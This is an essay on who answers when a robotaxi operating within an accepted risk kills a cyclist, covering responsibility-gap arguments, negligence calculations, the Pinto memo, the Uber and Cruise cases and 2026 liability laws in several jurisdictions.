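Engineers can add checks and written rules to a driving system, but some danger remains whenever the car moves. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) calls this residual risk, a term from the American standards institute NIST for the risk left after measures to reduce it. Someone has to decide that this risk is acceptable, even though it will occasionally kill people.

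Suppose a fleet makes ten million close passes a year, each with a one in ten million chance of killing the cyclist. The company calculated this risk, a manager approved it and a regulator let the service run. During the year, one cyclist dies. The car broke no traffic rule, its planner stayed below the maximum acceptable risk, and nobody chose her as the victim. Critics object that risk management treats her death as an expected harm for which nobody clearly answers.

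A single death cannot show whether the risk estimate was right. But the charge is about deaths that occur when the estimate is right, so more accurate data cannot resolve it.

Whether anyone "answers" for the cyclist depends on whether the word means blame, liability or a duty to explain. Blame is the judgement that somebody acted wrongly. Liability is an obligation to pay for the harm, and the law can place it on someone who did nothing wrong. A duty to explain requires a person or company to say what it decided and why. A company can therefore have to pay for a death and explain its decisions even when nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the subject differently, into four responsibility gaps, one of which concerns the duty to prevent harm.

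### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. An operating manual normally passes this control from the maker of a device to its user. For example, the person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets the house on fire, but the maker is responsible if it explodes.

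A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average waiting time will approach its minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias adds that a statistic such as "97% of lifts perform almost optimally" does not help settle who is responsible for an error. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

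This argument fits an AV fleet less well than a lift that keeps learning while in use. Waymo's engineers change the software between drives, and people approve a version before its release. The company can estimate how many cyclists will die, but not which ones. Not knowing the victim is no excuse in other cases. People blame a man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge even though he cannot tell which car he will hit. Unlike his act, the company's service has benefits and may replace more dangerous driving, so the risk it takes may be reasonable. Whether it deserves blame therefore depends on how good its reasons were for accepting the risk.

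Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should answer when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. He considers its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself. In a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), Sparrow argues that more autonomy makes it less fair to blame the designers, and that nobody can punish a machine. Blaming the officer would sometimes mean holding her entirely responsible for actions she did not control. Since he thinks somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

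That premise is less convincing on the road. When a well-maintained tyre bursts and a driver dies, people generally accept that nobody may be at fault. Matthias similarly says that when a remote-controlled vehicle is lost in a Martian sandstorm, society blames no one and shares the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. Few writers try to fill the gap by blaming the machine. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says that a responsible agent must be both autonomous and aware of the consequences of its actions, and she does not believe that current systems have this awareness.

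Other replies identify people who can be held responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility among the people in the military chain of command. A robotaxi company has a similar chain, from the engineer who proposes a weight to the executive who approves the release, with a regulator outside it. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of the office.

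According to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, Waymo accepted in advance that it is liable for the operation of its driving system. This helps victims, but a company can pay every claim as a cost of business without ever admitting that a decision was wrong.

Spreading responsibility can also leave no one responsible. Suppose three reviewers vote on whether new software is safe near cyclists and whether it is safe at night, and the company releases it if a majority votes yes on both questions.

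| Reviewer | Safe near cyclists | Safe at night | Would release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company releases the software, although two of the three reviewers think it unsafe. If a cyclist dies, Ben can point to his vote on night driving and Chloe to hers on cyclists. Ana can say that the other two outnumbered her but, between them, confirmed everything she believed. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a theorem by Braham and van Hees about decisions of roughly this kind. If a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility, it must be a dictatorship, in which one agent determines the result. Few companies would want one person to judge everything from sensors to brakes, but a law can make responsibility partly clearer by naming one company that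 answers for the release, whoever voted for it.

### What a risk calculation does to fault

A risk model makes individual blame harder to assign. A driver who squeezes past a cyclist makes one decision about one person, while an engineer who sets a weight in the model slightly too low affects millions of passing manoeuvres, almost all of them harmless. She may have meant well, and colleagues may have reviewed her choice.

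It can also supply evidence of fault that no human driver leaves behind. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a comparison. A person is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. On the US transport department's values, which Goodall uses, half a minute's wait behind the bicycle costs less than the risk to the cyclist if the AV carries one passenger, and more if it carries nine. With one passenger, a court could infer negligence from the company's own figures. With nine, the formula excuses the pass. Juries usually hear about a "reasonable person" instead of a formula, and they might well reject the idea that a cyclist loses her protection when a minibus is full. But they would at least be able to see the reasoning and reject it.

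The duty to explain depends most on the risk calculation, and is harder to meet if the car follows a learned policy. Strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, depends much less on that calculation.

### The Pinto problem

Records of this kind can be dangerous to the company that keeps them. In 1973 Ford estimated the value of preventing fuel leaks when vehicles roll over:

180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burnt vehicles × $700 ≈ $49.5 million.

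The change would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or $137.5 million, so the benefit did not justify it. Ford prepared the figures for federal regulators. They covered American vehicles in general and did not concern rear-end collisions, in which the fuel tank of Ford's small Pinto was prone to catch fire. But after Mother Jones magazine published them in 1977, they became known as the Pinto memo and were taken as proof that Ford had put a price on its customers' lives. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who had been badly burned in a Pinto. The jury had not seen the memo, but it had heard how little a safer tank would have cost. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

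Viscusi recounts in *Corporate risk analysis* that a Los Angeles jury in 1999 ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns to people in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had explicitly compared fire risks with the cost of design changes. The award was later reduced to about $1 billion. In Viscusi's experiments with mock jurors, carrying out such an analysis did not protect a company from punishment, and putting a higher value on life could even lead to a larger award.

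In *The Trolley and the Pinto* (2017), an article about cost-benefit analysis in automated driving, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith discussed the trolley problem and the Pinto case together. The trolley problem is about which trade-off a designer should choose, and the Pinto case shows what may happen to a designer who writes the choice down. If two companies accept the same risk and only one records it, a plaintiff's lawyer has better evidence against the company with the record. The law then rewards companies for not recording the calculation, even though its own test of negligence seems to call for one.

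Jurors may be angry that a company counted only its own costs, which is a better reason than a dislike of cost-benefit calculations. In the roundtable discussion *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), Koopman distinguishes managing a company's financial risk from making a product safe. These aims conflict when a repair costs more than the lawsuits it would prevent. Suppose a $15 million repair would prevent two deaths, which the company expects to settle for $5 million each. Leaving the fault in place saves the company $5 million. But at the transport department's figure of $9.6 million per death, the two lives are worth $19.2 million and the company should make the repair. Kuipers adds that managers are tempted to leave out the value of trust because it is hard to express in money.

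AV companies can avoid the memo by training a policy on driving data and never writing down how much delay justifies how much danger to a cyclist. Courts could discourage this by treating a missing analysis as a failing in itself. Legislatures could require every company to record its main trade-offs, so that no firm gains by leaving them out. They might also limit punitive damages for a trade-off that a company had fully disclosed to a regulator beforehand, without reducing the victim's compensation.

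### Who answered for Tempe and San Francisco

Uber settled with members of the dead woman's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the employee behind the wheel with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

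The death did involve a broken rule, since the Uber employee in the car was supposed to watch the road and had been looking at her phone. Koopman would not call the car autonomous, because he defines an AV as one in which nobody has real-time responsibility for driving. But other people had decided to delay braking for a second and to put one employee in the car instead of two. Koopman thinks the deeper cause was a poor safety culture and the lack of a real safety management system. No court convicted anyone for those decisions. The employee's lapse was easy to describe and prove, and it gave prosecutors a person to hold at fault.

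Cruise had nobody in the driver's seat, and the authorities took action against the company. About three weeks after the San Francisco crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement.

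Those three sums total about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them. The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million in a settlement. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Nobody had to show in court whether the decision to pull over was reasonable. In practice, the duty to explain was the easiest to enforce, because officials could compare the company's reports with its video without judging its software.

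### The laws in December 2026

The main legal systems that regulate driverless cars now send different claims to different people.

| Law | Who answers | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's 2021 act and the liability rules around it | The vehicle's keeper, through an insurer | The injured person | Harm from operating the vehicle, without proof of fault |
| | The manufacturer | The federal vehicle authority | A risk assessment and proof that the vehicle meets the technical rules |
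| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company that obtains authorisation | The government | Keeping the vehicle safe and lawful, and giving honest safety information |
| California's AB 1777 | The manufacturer or operator | Police and the state vehicle department | Traffic violations |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, or in some cases an importer or other supplier | The injured person | Harm from a defective product, including software |
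| UN rules on automated driving | The manufacturer | The authority that approves the vehicle | A safety case, a safety management system and reports from use |

German law handles the dead cyclist's claim most simply. A vehicle's keeper, usually the person or company that runs it, has long been liable for harm from its operation, except in cases such as force majeure. Parliament kept this rule for driverless vehicles and capped liability for deaths and injuries in one crash at €10 million, twice the usual limit. The family does not have to prove that the planner's weights were wrong. The keeper must also appoint a technical supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre from a distance, and must insure that person too. The supervisor does not have to watch every drive, so she is less likely to be unfairly blamed for a decision taken in half a second.

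British law reaches a similar result by different means. Under a 2018 act, an insurer compensates people when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and may then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 act makes the authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself and protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for that driving. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, and a more serious one if it causes death or serious injury. The government planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

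The act requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The comparison with a careful driver is stricter than the human average that robotaxi companies usually cite. But a fleet might meet both aims overall while moving some danger from passengers to cyclists. The Law Commission's 2022 report had recommended avoiding transfers of risk to vulnerable groups, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* also calls net safety too abstract and says companies should address the places and situations where the risk concentrates.

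California's law deals with conduct that already breaks a rule. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an illegal U-turn or for ignoring a school bus's stop sign, as ArentFox Schiff's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. This closes a gap, because a traffic ticket normally needs a driver. The company must also give police a way to reach a remote operator, and be able to direct its cars out of a restricted area within two minutes of an emergency request. The law doesn't cover a case where a car kills a cyclist during a lawful pass. The cyclist's family would have to sue, and since the United States has no federal liability standard for AVs, ArentFox Schiff expects courts to rely mainly on ordinary product liability.

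American juries sometimes hold the maker responsible. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash in which its driver-assistance system was on, though the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. A robotaxi has no driver to share the fault, so the argument in a robotaxi case would be about the software alone.

The EU directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer usually cannot escape liability by showing that its own later update caused the defect. This largely removes the excuse in Matthias's lift example that the machine had changed since it left the factory.

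The family must still show a defect, though, and a death within an accepted risk may not involve one. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The company could reply that nobody is entitled to expect a car that never kills, that a regulator had accepted the risk, and that the vehicle performed as promised. German keeper liability does not require a defect, so the European family that sues the keeper under German law can win a claim that it might lose against the manufacturer.

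The directive strengthens the family's position on the duty to explain. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. These rules discourage companies from hiding records, but they help less if no record exists, since a company can disclose only what it has or can compile.

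The UN rules, drafted at the UN Economic Commission for Europe for a vote in June 2026, require a manufacturer to assemble a safety case before an authority approves the vehicle. A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer must then monitor the fleet and report what goes wrong. A company that follows the rules therefore has to put at least some of its safety reasoning in writing. But the document goes to officials, and a cyclist who bears the risk may never see it. National law decides who compensates the cyclist for an injury.

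### Shifting liability to the authority that accepted the risk

Under the German legal doctrine of permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), a person who takes the required care while doing something useful but dangerous, such as driving, does not act wrongfully merely because harm follows. Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Keiichi Ito, who argues that the doctrine has always been lopsided because society permits motor traffic for its own benefit but puts almost the whole burden on an individual driver when harm occurs. Ito thinks this becomes untenable once no driver's judgement contributes to the crash.

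Under his proposal, AV accidents would be legally justified on a ground not written into statute, and liability would shift to the public authorities that approve and supervise the technology. Manufacturers would fund the payments through a scheme modelled on compensation for nuclear damage.

This meets much of the charge. The cyclist's family would know whom to claim from without having to find a defect, and the body that accepted the risk on everyone's behalf would answer for that decision. An official who must pay for deaths also has a reason to read the safety case carefully. *Acceptable Misalignment* argues that whether a risk is justified depends not only on its size but also on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. Ito's scheme offers redress from the body that has the power to accept the risk.

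The cyclist, however, has no say in the decision except as one voter among millions. How manufacturers share the fund's costs would also greatly affect their incentive to prevent deaths. Suppose two companies' vehicles drive the same distance, one company has four deaths a year and the other has one, and each death costs the fund $10 million. If they split the $50 million equally, each pays $25 million. If the worse company then cuts its deaths to one, the total falls to $20 million and each pays $10 million. The worse company has prevented deaths that would have cost the fund $30 million, but it saves only $15 million, and its competitor saves the other $15 million. Basing contributions on each company's own record would restore the full incentive, but with so few deaths, the amounts would depend partly on luck.

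Calling every accident justified also goes too far, because the public had not knowingly permitted Uber's one-second delay or Cruise's false report. A fair scheme would have to pay the victim first and then recover the money from a company that had hidden information or departed from what the authority approved. The authority would need records good enough to show whether a company had done either, and it might be reluctant to find that its approval had been a mistake.

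### Recording ethical choices in the safety case

In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander propose a way to record ethical decisions about risk. They start from the British legal duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Designs that satisfy this duty can still distribute risk differently. More sensitive object detection, for example, misses fewer people but causes more needless braking. Suppose one design is expected to cause eight injuries to cyclists and two to passengers, and another four to cyclists and six to passengers. If neither total can practicably be reduced further, both designs comply, and choosing between them is an ethical decision that nobody has to record.

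Menon and Alexander describe ten "risk profiles" that a company could adopt to state its choice. Under a severity profile, the company puts preventing catastrophic crashes first. Under fairness in improvement, it aims to make every group safer by a similar amount compared with human driving. Under fairness in outcome, it reduces the highest risks first until the groups face similar danger, which would give it reason to prefer the design with four and six injuries.

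The safety case then has to connect the profile to the car. For the cyclist, the company would state the principle and show that it complies with the law and social norms where the car drives. It would translate the principle into requirements, such as how reliably the car must detect bicycles, and give test results as evidence that the car meets them. It would also have to look for later behaviour that conflicts with the principle, including behaviour the software learns. After a crash, an investigator could work back through these steps to find where the reasoning failed and who had signed that step.

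The method leaves the choice of principle to the company. Menon and Alexander deliberately allow selfish principles because they want the document to contain the company's real reasons. In one of their examples, developers worried about their reputation give children priority over adults in a trolley-like emergency. Germany's ban on weighing people by age would rule this out, so a company there could not honestly claim to comply with the law. In most ordinary cases, such as the choice between the two injury totals, no law would stop a company from picking the design that favours its customers.

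Menon and Alexander also argue that companies must tell the public about these trade-offs, because people cannot consent to a risk they do not know about. They point out that the developer takes on much of the responsibility for driving decisions without facing the danger. Publication would help cyclists object, campaign or lobby a regulator, but it would not amount to consent, since a cyclist who dislikes the published profile still has to share the road with the car.

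The Pinto problem is the greatest practical obstacle. If a safety case said that a company chose a design "for reasons of self-interest (insurance)", as one of the examples does, it would be very damaging in front of a jury, so the company's lawyers would rewrite the sentence well before any trial. Regulators would probably get more honest documents if they asked less about motives and more about which designs the company rejected, how many injuries it expected for each group under each design, and who approved the choice. They could later compare the expected injuries with crash records.
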